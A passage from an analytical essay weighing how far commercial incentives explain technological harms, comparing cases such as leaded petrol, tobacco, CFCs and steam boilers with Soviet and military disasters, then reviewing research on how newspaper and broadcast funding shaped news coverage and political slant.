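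State-owned industries had the same reason to use a cheap additive. The Soviet Union restricted leaded petrol in some large cities but used it elsewhere. Algeria, whose state oil company ran the refineries, was the last country to sell it for cars and stopped only in July 2021. This suggests that public ownership alone would not have prevented the harm. The comparison is imperfect, however, because private companies still profited from selling the additive to state refineries. One of them, Innospec, admitted in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to win orders.

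### Tobacco

In 1950, when smoking was already a mass habit, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that lung cancer patients in London hospitals were much more likely to be smokers than other patients. Companies had long sold cigarettes for profit, but until about then they could say they did not know how deadly their product was.

Within four years American manufacturers had set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which funded scientists and told the public that the evidence was inconclusive. Privately, the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, a large cigarette company, wrote in 1963 that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it, and in 1969 an executive there wrote, "Doubt is our product". In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a US federal judge, ruled after a long trial that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.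 Her ruling is stronger evidence than the quotations alone, because she heard both sides, whereas lawyers who sue a company look for its most damaging documents.

The tobacco companies had no safe cigarette to sell instead. They could have told their customers the truth, but that would have reduced sales, so it is much easier to connect the deception to a financial motive here than in most industries.

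In 1994 Mississippi sued the tobacco companies to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers, and other states followed. Third Bit's *Regulation Works* describes the 1998 settlement, in which the companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years and to disband the bodies they had used to spread doubt. The companies raised their prices to cover the payments, so the settlement worked rather like a Pigouvian tax.

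The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 12% in the early 2020s. Tobacco companies still earn more when they sell more cigarettes, but taxes, smoking bans and better information reduced demand. A government can therefore greatly reduce a harm without removing the company's incentive to cause it. Public ownership does not remove that incentive either. The Chinese state owns the world's largest cigarette maker and collects both its profits and the tax on its sales.

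### CFCs

In 1928 Midgley helped to invent the first commercial chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as refrigerants. Refrigerators then used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. CFCs were neither flammable nor poisonous, and for more than 40 years they seemed much safer.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. No manufacturer had known this, so the profit motive cannot explain why the harm began. Soviet state factories made the same mistake. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency's collection of similar histories, accepts in its conclusions that nobody could have foreseen some costly harms, but it also reports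 many cases where people ignored clear warnings.

The events after 1974 are a better test. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but argued that the evidence so far was too weak. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Around 1980 the threat of further rules receded, and DuPont cut back its research on substitutes. The substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal.

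In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont came out in favour of international limits in 1986, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve the use of the main CFCs. Many people attribute DuPont's change of mind to money, since limits would create a market for substitutes that DuPont was well placed to supply. That may well explain its position in 1986, but it does less to explain the company's reversal in March 1988. On 4 March DuPont's chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify ending production. On 15 March a NASA-organised panel of scientists reported that ozone was also thinning over the populated northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

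Governments had signed the Protocol months before the chairman's refusal, so the prospect of selling substitutes can hardly have changed much in those three weeks, whereas the evidence had changed. New evidence most likely persuaded DuPont to reverse its position at a time when regulation had already reduced what it would lose by doing so. In the 1970s, the same company had gone to court to keep lead in petrol, where it had much less to gain from a ban.

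### Steam boilers

The harm from steam boiler explosions was obvious without scientific investigation. In 1848 the US Commissioner of Patents counted 233 explosions on American steamboats since 1816, with more than 2,500 deaths. Owners on the western rivers liked high-pressure engines because they were lighter and cheaper than low-pressure ones, and passengers liked fast, cheap travel.

Passengers could not judge the state of a boiler. An owner stood to lose his boat if the boiler burst, but a western riverboat lasted only about five years anyway, so he had little more reason to maintain it than Pigou's farmer had to maintain his land near the end of a lease. Ignorance was another cause, as engineers disagreed about why boilers burst until the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran federally funded experiments in the 1830s.

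Congress's first boiler law, passed in 1838, required inspections every six months and told courts to presume the owner negligent if a boiler burst. But it gave inspectors no technical standards and made owners pay the inspectors' fees. Explosions continued to kill people. One possible reason, following Shavell's argument about companies that cannot pay damages, is that an owner whose main asset was a steamboat might have had little left to pay with after it blew up.

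In 1852 Congress passed a much stricter law for passenger boats. It capped boiler pressure, required boilers to be tested with water at above their working pressure, and set up a federal inspection service that also licensed pilots and engineers. Deaths from explosions on these boats fell in the following years but did not stop. In April 1865 the army was paying the captain of the *Sultana* a fee for every freed prisoner he carried. He had a leaking boiler patched because a proper repair would have taken days. The boat was carrying several times its legal load when the boilers exploded, and more than 1,100 people died.

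The acts of 1838 and 1852 provide the best evidence on whether incentives or rules made steam boilers safer. The 1838 act relied heavily on liability and failed, while the 1852 act added standards that an inspector could check and did better. But the effects of rules and incentives are hard to separate, because the threat of losing a licence also gives an engineer an incentive to run boilers safely.

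Factory boilers were insured before most regulation of them existed. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. It had to pay when one exploded, so it profited from preventing explosions. The inspections met Shavell's condition for insurance to make firms safer, which is that the insurer can observe how careful they are. How much safer they became is hard to tell, because the firms that bought this insurance may already have been the careful ones.

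After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, the state adopted detailed boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers followed with a model code, first issued in 1914, which other states gradually made law. Explosions became rare, but steel and boiler design were improving at the same time. Checkable standards and people with a stake in enforcing them seem to have worked well together, but nobody knows how well either would have worked alone.

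### Why disasters are a biased sample

Historians write about leaded petrol because it did so much damage, which makes it hard to tell from such cases whether the profit motive caused the harm. If companies launch 1,000 products for profit and 20 do grave harm, a historian who studies only those 20 will find a profit motive every time, but the other 980 had one too. Comparisons within a case suffer less from this problem. Sunoco can be compared with rivals that sold petrol to the same drivers in the same years, and GM before 1962 with GM afterwards.

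The European Environment Agency has made the most systematic collection of such cases. All 14 in its 2001 volume are what it calls false negatives, in which somebody gave an early warning and nobody took preventive action. The introduction to the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) says that the harms in the historical chapters "for the most part have been caused by irresponsible corporations". The editors chose the topics on the advice of an advisory board and other experts, and commissioned chapters from people who had worked on each subject. Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the chapter on lead, had shown in the 1970s that children with more lead in their teeth did worse at school. He later faced two inquiries into his research after accusations linked to the lead industry, and both vindicated him. He knew the subject unusually well, but he was also a party to the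 dispute.

The European Environment Agency does not blame companies alone. Its *Science for precautionary decision-making* quotes the preface to the 2001 volume, according to which a lack of political will to reduce hazards seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. This fits the history of lead, where the 1926 committee asked for more research and the government never funded it.

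The editors knew that a collection of ignored warnings also needed some false alarms. For the first volume they asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but found none they considered suitable. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 cases that other writers, many of them critics of regulation, had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

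Four of the 88 cases passed. In one, the US government set out in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. It stopped at about 40 million people, after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The others were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the US regulator's long reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize against a blight that did not return in force. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. The rest failed for other reasons, such as that no regulator had acted.

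Hansen and Tickner show that critics of regulation often dismiss warnings as false alarms too soon, but their evidence is weaker for the conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. Their definition of a false alarm excludes the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because health agencies continued to recommend it, even though frightened British parents kept their children from getting it. It also excludes the halt in building American nuclear plants, which one critic blames for the country's dependence on fossil fuels. Some of the unsettled cases may yet prove to be false alarms, and Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the 88 cases differently. The main problem is that the agency's editors chose the ignored warnings while their critics supplied the alleged false alarms, so comparing four false alarms with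 23 ignored warnings cannot show how often a warning about a new technology is right.

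## Technological harms without a profit motive

If technological harm comes largely from the pursuit of profit, organisations that do not seek profit should cause much less of it. The Soviet state and the American military both ran dangerous technologies without shareholders, and their records show that other pressures can also lead to harm.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Officials said the victims had caught it from contaminated meat and sick animals. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) therefore relies on autopsy notes, gravestones, interviews with families and a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to pay compensation.

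Most of the victims had lived or worked in a strip about 4 km long that began at a military microbiology facility. Farther along the same line, up to 50 km away, sheep and cattle had died. Several army reservists who caught the disease had started a course nearby on 2 April, and the first patients fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. Meselson and his co-authors concluded that anthrax spores, probably less than a gram, had escaped from the facility that day.

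They left open why the spores escaped. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives a common later account, in which workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours without one. That could happen in any factory, but this one was making a weapon in a city because the Soviet Union wanted an advantage over its rivals. The work breached a treaty the Soviet Union had signed in 1972.

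Officers therefore had a strong reason to hide the leak. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known. This is plausible because patients most often fell ill nine or ten days after the leak, and one about six weeks after it, which left time to give antibiotics to people downwind. Health teams did treat patients' households and later offered vaccinations, but they also spent time confiscating and burning meat at checkpoints.

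### Chernobyl

After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, Soviet officials put nearly all the blame on its operators. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found this plausible at first. They changed their view in *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), after learning of reactor faults that Soviet officials had left out of their 1986 account.

Two faults mattered most. In the reactor's condition that night, more steam in the cooling water increased the power, and more power made more steam. Operators shut the reactor down by lowering control rods, but the rods had graphite sections that could briefly raise the power at the bottom of the core as they went in. The operators had withdrawn almost all the rods and were running a test at 200 megawatts of heat, although the plan called for at least 700. The advisers thought that lowering the rods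 was probably the final step in causing the accident, though they could not be certain.

Engineers had discovered the fault in the rods in 1983, when they started up a similar reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief design organisation told the other plants that it would limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but it never did. The operators at Chernobyl broke some rules, but nobody had told them how dangerous this could be.

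The ministries that built and ran the Chernobyl plant had production targets to meet, even though they had no shareholders. A Soviet commission, whose report the IAEA published with its own, found that bonuses and penalties encouraged staff to put planned output before safety. The ministries had picked this type of reactor over two others because the equipment was easier to get, although their own documents rated it worst on engineering and economic grounds. The nuclear regulator was only three years old and belonged to the state authorities that built the plants and generated the electricity. The IAEA's advisers called the regulatory system "unable to counter pressures for production". A private owner who paid bonuses for output would have created much the same pressure.

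### The Aral Sea

In 1960 the Aral Sea, in Soviet Central Asia, was the fourth-largest lake in the world. Soviet planners then took more and more water from its two rivers to irrigate cotton and other crops. The geographer Philip Micklin reported in *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* that by 1987 the lake had lost 40% of its area and two-thirds of its water. The commercial fish catch, 48,000 tonnes in 1957, had fallen to zero. Each year the wind carried an estimated 43 million tonnes of salt from the dry bed onto the surrounding land.

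Soviet planners had predicted that the Aral Sea would shrink. Some experts thought this worthwhile because a cubic metre of river water was worth far more to agriculture than to the lake. They weighed the gains from farming against tangible benefits of the lake, such as fish, but dismissed the danger of salt storms because they expected a hard crust to form on the dry bed. A few scientists warned of serious damage, and the planners ignored them. The result was an externality of the kind Pigou described, since the planners got the credit for the cotton while fishermen and people downwind suffered much of the harm.

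*Asia's Environments* (2021) reports that the losses were evident by the mid-1960s, but planners kept expanding the cotton fields well into the 1980s to meet growing quotas. Mandala Projects' *ICE Case Studies* notes that the Soviet state exported cotton for hard currency, so the motive for meeting these quotas was closer to profit than it looks.

The lake did not recover after Soviet planning ended. In 2010 farmers in the region irrigated 8.1 million hectares, slightly more than in Soviet times, and according to Micklin's *Irrigation in the Aral Sea Basin* they used only somewhat less water. By then the region's farming depended on irrigation, so the new governments had their own reasons to continue it.

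### Bombers on alert

In the 1960s the US Air Force kept bombers with nuclear weapons in the air around the clock, so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On 24 January 1961 one of these B-52s broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The parachute on one of them opened and its trigger mechanisms engaged, as if the crew had released it on purpose.

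Parker Jones, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia National Laboratories, later reviewed the accident. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) summarises his memo, in which he wrote that only one low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion. The bomb had three other safety mechanisms, but one did not work in the air and the break-up of the aircraft had defeated the other two. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Final switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013) explains that Jones was checking a popular account of the accident and corrected several errors in it, including an exaggerated figure for the bomb's power. His willingness to correct that account makes his agreement that the bomb had come close to exploding more credible.

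Boeing had made money by selling the bombers, but the government decided to keep them loaded and in the air. It wanted weapons ready at any moment, and readiness competed with safety. The flights went on for seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). Another armed B-52 crashed in Spain in 1966, and the Pentagon stopped the flights only after a third crash, in Greenland in 1968.

### When every motive counts as an incentive

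In all four cases, the people in charge stood to gain from putting the public at risk, whether the gain was a bonus, a fulfilled quota, a military advantage or a kept secret. These are misaligned incentives, and so are a government's reasons for broadcasting propaganda on state radio. The cases are therefore consistent with the broad claim that misaligned incentives cause much of the harm from technology, but commercial incentives explain very little of what happened in them.

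But the broad claim could become empty, because everyone who acts deliberately has some motive. If the planner who drains a lake and the scientist who risks her career to object are both following incentives, no evidence could count against the claim.

The claim also loses most of its practical use when it is broadened to cover incentives of every kind. A critic who blames advertising can propose a tax on advertising revenue, but blaming "incentives" doesn't identify a remedy, because a production quota, a military secret and an arms race need quite different ones. Public ownership, for example, would not have helped at Chernobyl, because the state already owned the plant.

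The claim that incentives cause technological harm remains meaningful without a profit motive if critics identify the reward, show who offered it, and find people who behaved better without it. The Soviet commission on Chernobyl identified the reward and who offered it. But nobody knows whether the night shift would have stopped the test if their bonuses had depended on safety, because they did not understand the danger.

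### Ignorance and the early use of X-rays

Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays at the end of 1895 and chose not to patent it. Within months doctors across Europe and America were using them, and many tested their machines each morning by looking at the bones in their own hands. They developed burns that would not heal, and later cancers. Clarence Dally, who worked on X-rays for Thomas Edison, died in 1904 after surgeons amputated both his arms, and Edison gave up the work. A memorial in Hamburg lists more than 350 people who died from working with X-rays or radium.

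A misaligned incentive cannot explain why these people hurt themselves. They had more to gain than anyone from avoiding the harm, but they did not know about the danger.

Ignorance is a much weaker explanation for the X-ray machines that shoe shops installed from the 1920s to let customers see their toes inside new shoes. Doctors had known for decades that X-rays could burn skin and cause cancer, but the machines attracted customers, and no American state banned them until Pennsylvania did in 1957.

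### Accidents in complex systems

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will fail badly even if everyone who runs them is competent and means well. He had studied the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He thought two properties make a system dangerous. The first is *complexity*, which means that small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators cannot understand in time. The second is *tight coupling*, which means that each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to pause and fix the problem.

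A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a room-booking error rarely disrupts the whole term. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Nuclear plants and nuclear weapons are both complex and tightly coupled, and adding safety devices may not help because each one makes the system more complex. Perrow concluded that people should give up both technologies.

A false alarm in 1979 fits his theory well. On 9 November, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command showed 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The Union of Concerned Scientists traces the alarm to a technician who had mistakenly put a training tape into the operational computer. The system automatically passed such warnings to other command centres, as its designers had intended, according to a memo to the president that the Archive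 also published. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. The training was meant to help staff do their work better, and nobody gained from the alarm.

But officers had time to check, and satellites showed no missiles. Within about six minutes, leaders had decided against retaliating. The system was less tightly coupled than it might have been. This shows the main difficulty with Perrow's theory, which is that complexity and coupling are hard to measure in advance, so an analyst can find plenty of both in almost any system that has already failed.

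Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, has argued that Perrow's theory of normal accidents fits very few accidents, and that poor management explains even Three Mile Island better. A valve like the one that failed there had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island. Perrow himself later accepted that several famous disasters, including Chernobyl, were not normal accidents in his sense. Chernobyl's designers had known about the flaw in its control rods for three years before the explosion, and they replaced the rods in similar reactors afterward.

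### Thalidomide

Ignorance and the profit motive both contributed to the harm caused by the drug thalidomide. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957 and advertised it as exceptionally safe. Pregnant women took it to sleep or to relieve nausea. About 10,000 children worldwide were born with missing or shortened limbs and other injuries, and many died young.

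Grünenthal did not know that thalidomide harmed unborn children. No law required the company to test for this, and the usual tests on rats might have missed the effect. But from 1959 doctors reported that the drug damaged adults' nerves, and the company kept promoting it as safe. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, told the company he suspected that the drug was causing birth defects. The company withdrew it in West Germany within two weeks, after a newspaper published his warning. In Japan it stayed on sale until September 1962.

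The best evidence about prevention comes from countries that never approved thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, a drug reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it from September 1960 onwards, despite repeated pressure from the American company that wanted to sell it. She was worried about nerve damage and wanted better evidence of safety. Only 17 American children are known to have suffered birth defects from trial samples. East Germany's state reviewers also rejected the drug. The American company wanted profits as much as Grünenthal, the drug's West German maker, did, so the difference came from a regulator with the power to refuse, which both market and planned economies could provide.

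### Counting the harms

Whether commercial incentives are "largely" to blame depends on what one counts.

| What one counts | Products and services sold for profit | State programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 4: leaded petrol, cigarettes, CFCs, steam boilers | 4: Sverdlovsk, Chernobyl, the Aral Sea, bombers on alert |
| Deaths to date | About 100 million from tobacco in the twentieth century | At least 66 at Sverdlovsk and perhaps 4,000 from Chernobyl |
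| Worst possible outcome | Up to 1 billion deaths from tobacco in this century | More than 5 billion deaths from a nuclear war |

The tie in the first row means nothing, because anyone could break it by adding one more disaster.

Tobacco has the largest death toll in the second row. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that it killed 100 million people in the twentieth century. A group of UN agencies and governments estimated in 2005 that radiation from Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. Researchers who include low doses across Europe predict several times as many deaths. Nobody has a reliable death toll for the drying of the Aral Sea, although 17 Moments in Soviet History's *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* reports that infant mortality in one nearby republic was the highest in the Soviet Union.

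Even in this row, private companies do not account for all 100 million deaths, because state monopolies in China, the Soviet Union, France and elsewhere sold many of the cigarettes. The row also leaves out deaths from technology that people used to kill on purpose. The Second World War alone killed more than 60 million people, many of them with bombs, shells and guns. Counting those deaths would bring the death toll from states much closer to that from tobacco, and adding other wars could make it higher.

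State weapons dominate the third row. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* cites a WHO estimate that 50 kg of anthrax spores released over a densely populated city would kill 95,000 people. That is at least 50,000 times the amount that probably escaped at Sverdlovsk. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, because soot would block sunlight.

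Possible deaths should be weighted by their probability, however. If such a war would kill five billion people, a 2% chance of it amounts to 100 million expected deaths, as many as tobacco caused in the twentieth century. Nobody can say with confidence whether the chance this century is above or below 2%. Commercial products can also threaten the whole world. Without the Montreal Protocol, CFCs might have destroyed most of the ozone layer by the 2060s.

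No study seems to have taken a broad sample of technological harms and coded each one by cause. The closest, *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, covers only pathogens. It separates accidents in state weapons programmes from those in scientific research and those caused by mislabelling or wrongly distributing a pathogen. These categories describe the activity rather than the motive, so a leak from a drug company's laboratory could fall into the same class as one from a university's. To determine how much technological harm has commercial causes, researchers would need a representative sample and would have to decide beforehand whether to count cases, deaths or risks.

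## Newspapers, radio and television: what changed with who paid

Readers, advertisers, political parties and governments have all paid for the news at some point. Researchers can therefore compare the same medium under different funders and see which harms appeared or disappeared when the funding changed.

### The penny press

According to The Cairo Review's *Death of the Newsroom?*, subscribers to the first American newspapers paid nearly the full cost of producing them, because the papers carried very few advertisements. By the early 1830s most New York dailies cost six cents and served merchants or the followers of a political party. In September 1833 the printer Benjamin Day began selling the *Sun* for a penny. Boys sold it in the street, and advertisers paid much of the cost.

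Day needed many readers, so he filled the *Sun* with crime and gossip. In August 1835 it ran a series of articles claiming that the astronomer John Herschel had seen herds of bison and bat-winged men on the moon. Richard Adams Locke, who worked for the paper, had made it all up. The *Sun* soon claimed the largest circulation in the world, and it seems to have suffered little when the hoax was exposed.

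In the 1890s Joseph Pulitzer's *World* and William Randolph Hearst's *Journal* competed for New York readers with scandals, huge headlines and some invented news. When the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour in February 1898, killing about 260 men, the *Journal* announced within two days that an enemy had done it, though nobody knew the cause. The United States was at war with Spain by the end of April. Many historians doubt the popular story that the two papers caused the war, since the rebellion in Cuba and the loss of the ship gave politicians other reasons to fight.

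Street sales, as well as advertising, rewarded sensational news. A paper sold in the street needs a startling front page every day, even if readers pay its whole cost, whereas yearly subscribers have already paid. But a paper could rely on advertising without being sensational. The *New York Times* depended on advertisers and sold to the same city as the *World* and the *Journal*. In October 1898 Adolph Ochs, who had bought the struggling paper two years earlier, cut its price from three cents to one. The *Times* kept its sober tone, and its circulation roughly tripled within a year.

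### How advertising loosened the parties' hold

Most American newspapers of the nineteenth century openly belonged to a political party. Parties rewarded them with public money, often by paying them to print new laws. One Brooklyn law allowed four official party papers to share up to $100,000 for this work. In return, the parties expected obedience. When the *Free Press*, the official Democratic paper in Detroit, refused to support the party's candidate for president in 1872, its editor had to raise money to buy out an owner who disagreed with him.

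*The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) traced the decline of this system, using newspaper directories to record the politics of daily papers in 152 American cities. The share of papers calling themselves independent rose from 11% in 1870 to 62% in 1920, or to 40% excluding those that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic". The independents' share of circulation rose from 26% to 73%.

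A newspaper can call itself independent and still be biased, so Gentzkow and his co-authors also looked at what the papers printed. In a collection of scanned newspapers, mostly from small towns, the word "slander" appeared about a twelfth as often as "January" in the 1850s and a thirtieth as often by the 1920s. They then compared how 17 papers covered each of two corruption scandals, 50 years apart.

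The *Sun*, which had published the moon hoax, broke the first of these stories in September 1872. It printed a letter suggesting that a congressman had used shares in Crédit Mobilier, a railway construction company, to buy the favour of other politicians, nearly all of them Republicans. Eight of the 17 papers supported the Republican president, Ulysses Grant. Four of the eight never properly reported the letter that month, and the other four were about two weeks late. When the Republican papers did mention the affair, they filled their articles with words such as "lie". Independent papers gave the affair about nine times as large a share of their space as the Republican papers did.

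The Teapot Dome scandal, over leases of government oil reserves, began in 1922. By then reporters had almost stopped calling people liars. Party papers still suppressed news, and three Republican papers printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks. But most people in the cities could now read about the leases in an independent paper.

To explain the change, Gentzkow and his co-authors modelled an owner who has a story that would embarrass his political friends. He prints it if

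Extra readers × (advertising income per reader − cost of printing a copy) > value to him of suppressing the story

Suppose a story would attract 10,000 extra readers, each of whom brings in two cents from advertisers and costs one cent to supply. Printing it earns $100, so a mayor who offers the owner $150 can keep it out of the paper. If the city doubles in size and the story attracts 20,000 extra readers, printing it earns $200 and the mayor's offer is too low. Higher advertising rates or cheaper newsprint would have the same effect.

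In this model, the pursuit of attention makes newspapers more informative because readers want to know about the scandal. But the model assumes that nobody can invent a story. If an owner can, the same incentive gives him a reason to print false stories, such as one about winged men on the moon. In 1872, papers with more readers generally reported more of the facts about Crédit Mobilier, but the *New York Herald*, another of the original penny papers, had an enormous circulation and was remarkably uninformative.

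The model also does not show how much of the change advertising caused. Between 1870 and 1920, cities grew, paper and printing became much cheaper, and more newspapers competed. Advertising's share of newspapers' income also rose, from half in 1880 to 64% in 1910. Gentzkow and his co-authors could not separate the effects of these changes. They estimated that the growth of cities explained about a third of the rise in the independents' share of circulation, and presumed that the other changes explained much of the rest.

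*Newspapers and Parties* (Petrova, 2011) directly tested whether advertising was linked to newspapers' political independence. In a 2009 working paper version, Petrova studied 7,319 newspapers between 1880 and 1885, about a quarter of them independent, using an advertising agency's yearly directory of each paper's politics, circulation and advertising rate. Where the amount a city's advertisers paid per reader was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average), a paper was 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to be independent.

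This might have happened because independent papers could charge advertisers more, rather than because advertising made papers independent. Petrova therefore looked for changes in advertising rates that the papers had not caused. In Massachusetts, some towns restricted outdoor posters, which competed with newspapers for advertising, and some restricted the distribution of handbills and newspapers in the street, which made newspaper advertising less profitable. A scandal over a patent medicine advertisement painted on a rock near Niagara Falls had set off a wave of these rules, and it presumably had nothing to do with whether the local paper supported a party. Papers were again more likely to be independent where the rules favoured newspaper advertising. But the sample was small, and the estimated effect was 6 to 10 points without Boston and 44 to 73 points with it, so the direction of the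 effect is much more certain than its size.

Petrova also found that although county capitals were generally larger and richer than other towns, their papers were less likely to be independent, probably because county governments had printing contracts to give out. New papers were more likely to support a party if they started in a presidential election year. Independent dailies sold more copies than party dailies, but independent weeklies sold fewer than party weeklies. Some editors may simply have valued their freedom, which advertising revenue made financially possible.

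Extra newspapers may also have benefited democracy. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2009) estimates that one more paper raised voter turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, based on the openings and closings of American dailies between 1869 and 2004. If so, advertisers who kept a paper in business were also paying for a benefit to people who never bought it, a positive externality of the kind Pigou described.

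### When the advertiser has something to hide

Advertisers can demand that a publication not cover a subject, as parties did. In 1992 Kenneth Warner and two colleagues published a study of how 99 American magazines had covered the dangers of smoking over 25 years. In a given year, a women's magazine had an 11% chance of publishing an article on the subject if it carried no cigarette advertisements, and a 5% chance if it did. The tobacco companies' money may not explain all of this difference, because editors who cared less about smoking may have been more willing to accept the advertisements. Still, the difference is consistent with Brin and Page's argument that a search engine will favour its advertisers, and the reduced coverage probably helped the tobacco companies keep the public in doubt.

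Governments buy advertisements too. *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (2011) compares the front pages of Argentina's four main newspapers with government spending on advertising in them between 1998 and 2007. In months when that spending was one standard deviation higher, a newspaper devoted 0.23 of a front page less to government corruption. The pattern holds for the same newspaper under the same president, so the explanation is not just that governments advertised more in newspapers that had always been friendly. Governments may partly have been rewarding newspapers for covering corruption less that month, but such rewards would also have given newspapers a financial reason to do so.

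Advertising therefore protects a newspaper's independence best when the money comes from many advertisers and the newspaper doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. A department store can withdraw its advertisements over an unfavourable story, but a newspaper with 200 other advertisers can afford to print it. In another research paper, Petrova points out that advertising revenue has grown over the past century without making the media independent everywhere.

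### Readers, owners and political slant

*What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) tested the claim, often made by critics of the press, that rich owners cause its political slant. The study covered 433 American dailies, which together had 74% of the country's daily circulation. Gentzkow and Shapiro identified phrases that one party in Congress used much more than the other. In 2005, for example, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. They then measured whether the language in each paper's news articles was closer to that of Republicans or Democrats. This method shows how papers differ in slant, but not which of them is closest to the truth.

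Even within a single city, right-leaning papers sold better in postcodes where a larger share of political donations went to Republicans, and left-leaning papers sold better where more went to Democrats. The politics of a paper's potential readers explained about 20% of the variation in slant, while who owned the paper explained about 4%, too little to distinguish from chance. On average, a paper's slant was close to the one that would have earned it the most money.

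Newspapers might have shaped their readers' politics instead of adapting to them. To check, Gentzkow and Shapiro used church attendance, which predicts how people vote but which a local paper is unlikely to change. Readers' politics and newspapers' slant were still related.

These results suggest that newspapers seeking profit reflected their readers' own preferences. A paper funded entirely by subscriptions would have had the same reason to flatter its readers, as Wiblin suspected when Harris recommended subscriptions for social media. The study shows that replacing one commercial owner with another made little difference. Because nearly all the owners wanted profits, it doesn't show what a public or charitable owner would have done.

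Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, studied three American channels: CNN, the conservative Fox News, and MSNBC, which moved to the left from about 2006 as a business strategy. People watch a channel more if it has a low number, because they reach it sooner as they flick through the list. Cable companies had often numbered new channels in the order they joined, so a channel's number in a given town was partly luck. Martin and Yurukoglu found that Fox News did not have systematically lower numbers in places that already voted Republican.

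A lower channel number led people to watch Fox News for about two and a half more minutes a week, which raised the Republican share of the vote among them by 0.3 percentage points. Martin and Yurukoglu used a model of viewers and voters to estimate that removing the channel would have reduced the Republican presidential candidate's vote share by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The estimates for the later elections rely heavily on the model. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effects were larger than he and Martin had expected. They found no clear effect of MSNBC on votes.

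In the model, viewers prefer news that agrees with them, the news pushes their views further in the same direction, and they then watch more of it. The resulting increase in polarization was about as large as the one recorded in surveys of the American public, which was fairly small.

Martin and Yurukoglu also calculated which slant would have attracted the largest audience to Fox News, and found it was "much more centrist" than the channel's real one. If they are right, audience demand does not fully explain the slant. The channel's owner or managers may have given up viewers for political influence. But a smaller, more devoted audience could also have been more profitable than a larger one. Besides selling advertising, a channel collects a fee from cable companies for each household they supply, and the companies will pay more for a channel whose viewers would cancel their subscriptions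 without it.

### What entertainment television did to its viewers

In the early 1980s Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network, later called Mediaset, spread across Italy. It showed films, soap operas, game shows and cartoons, and almost no news until 1991. The public broadcaster, RAI, offered more news and educational programmes. Reception of Berlusconi's channels depended partly on the hills between a town and the nearest transmitter. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) uses this variation to compare towns that received the channels early with similar towns that received them later.

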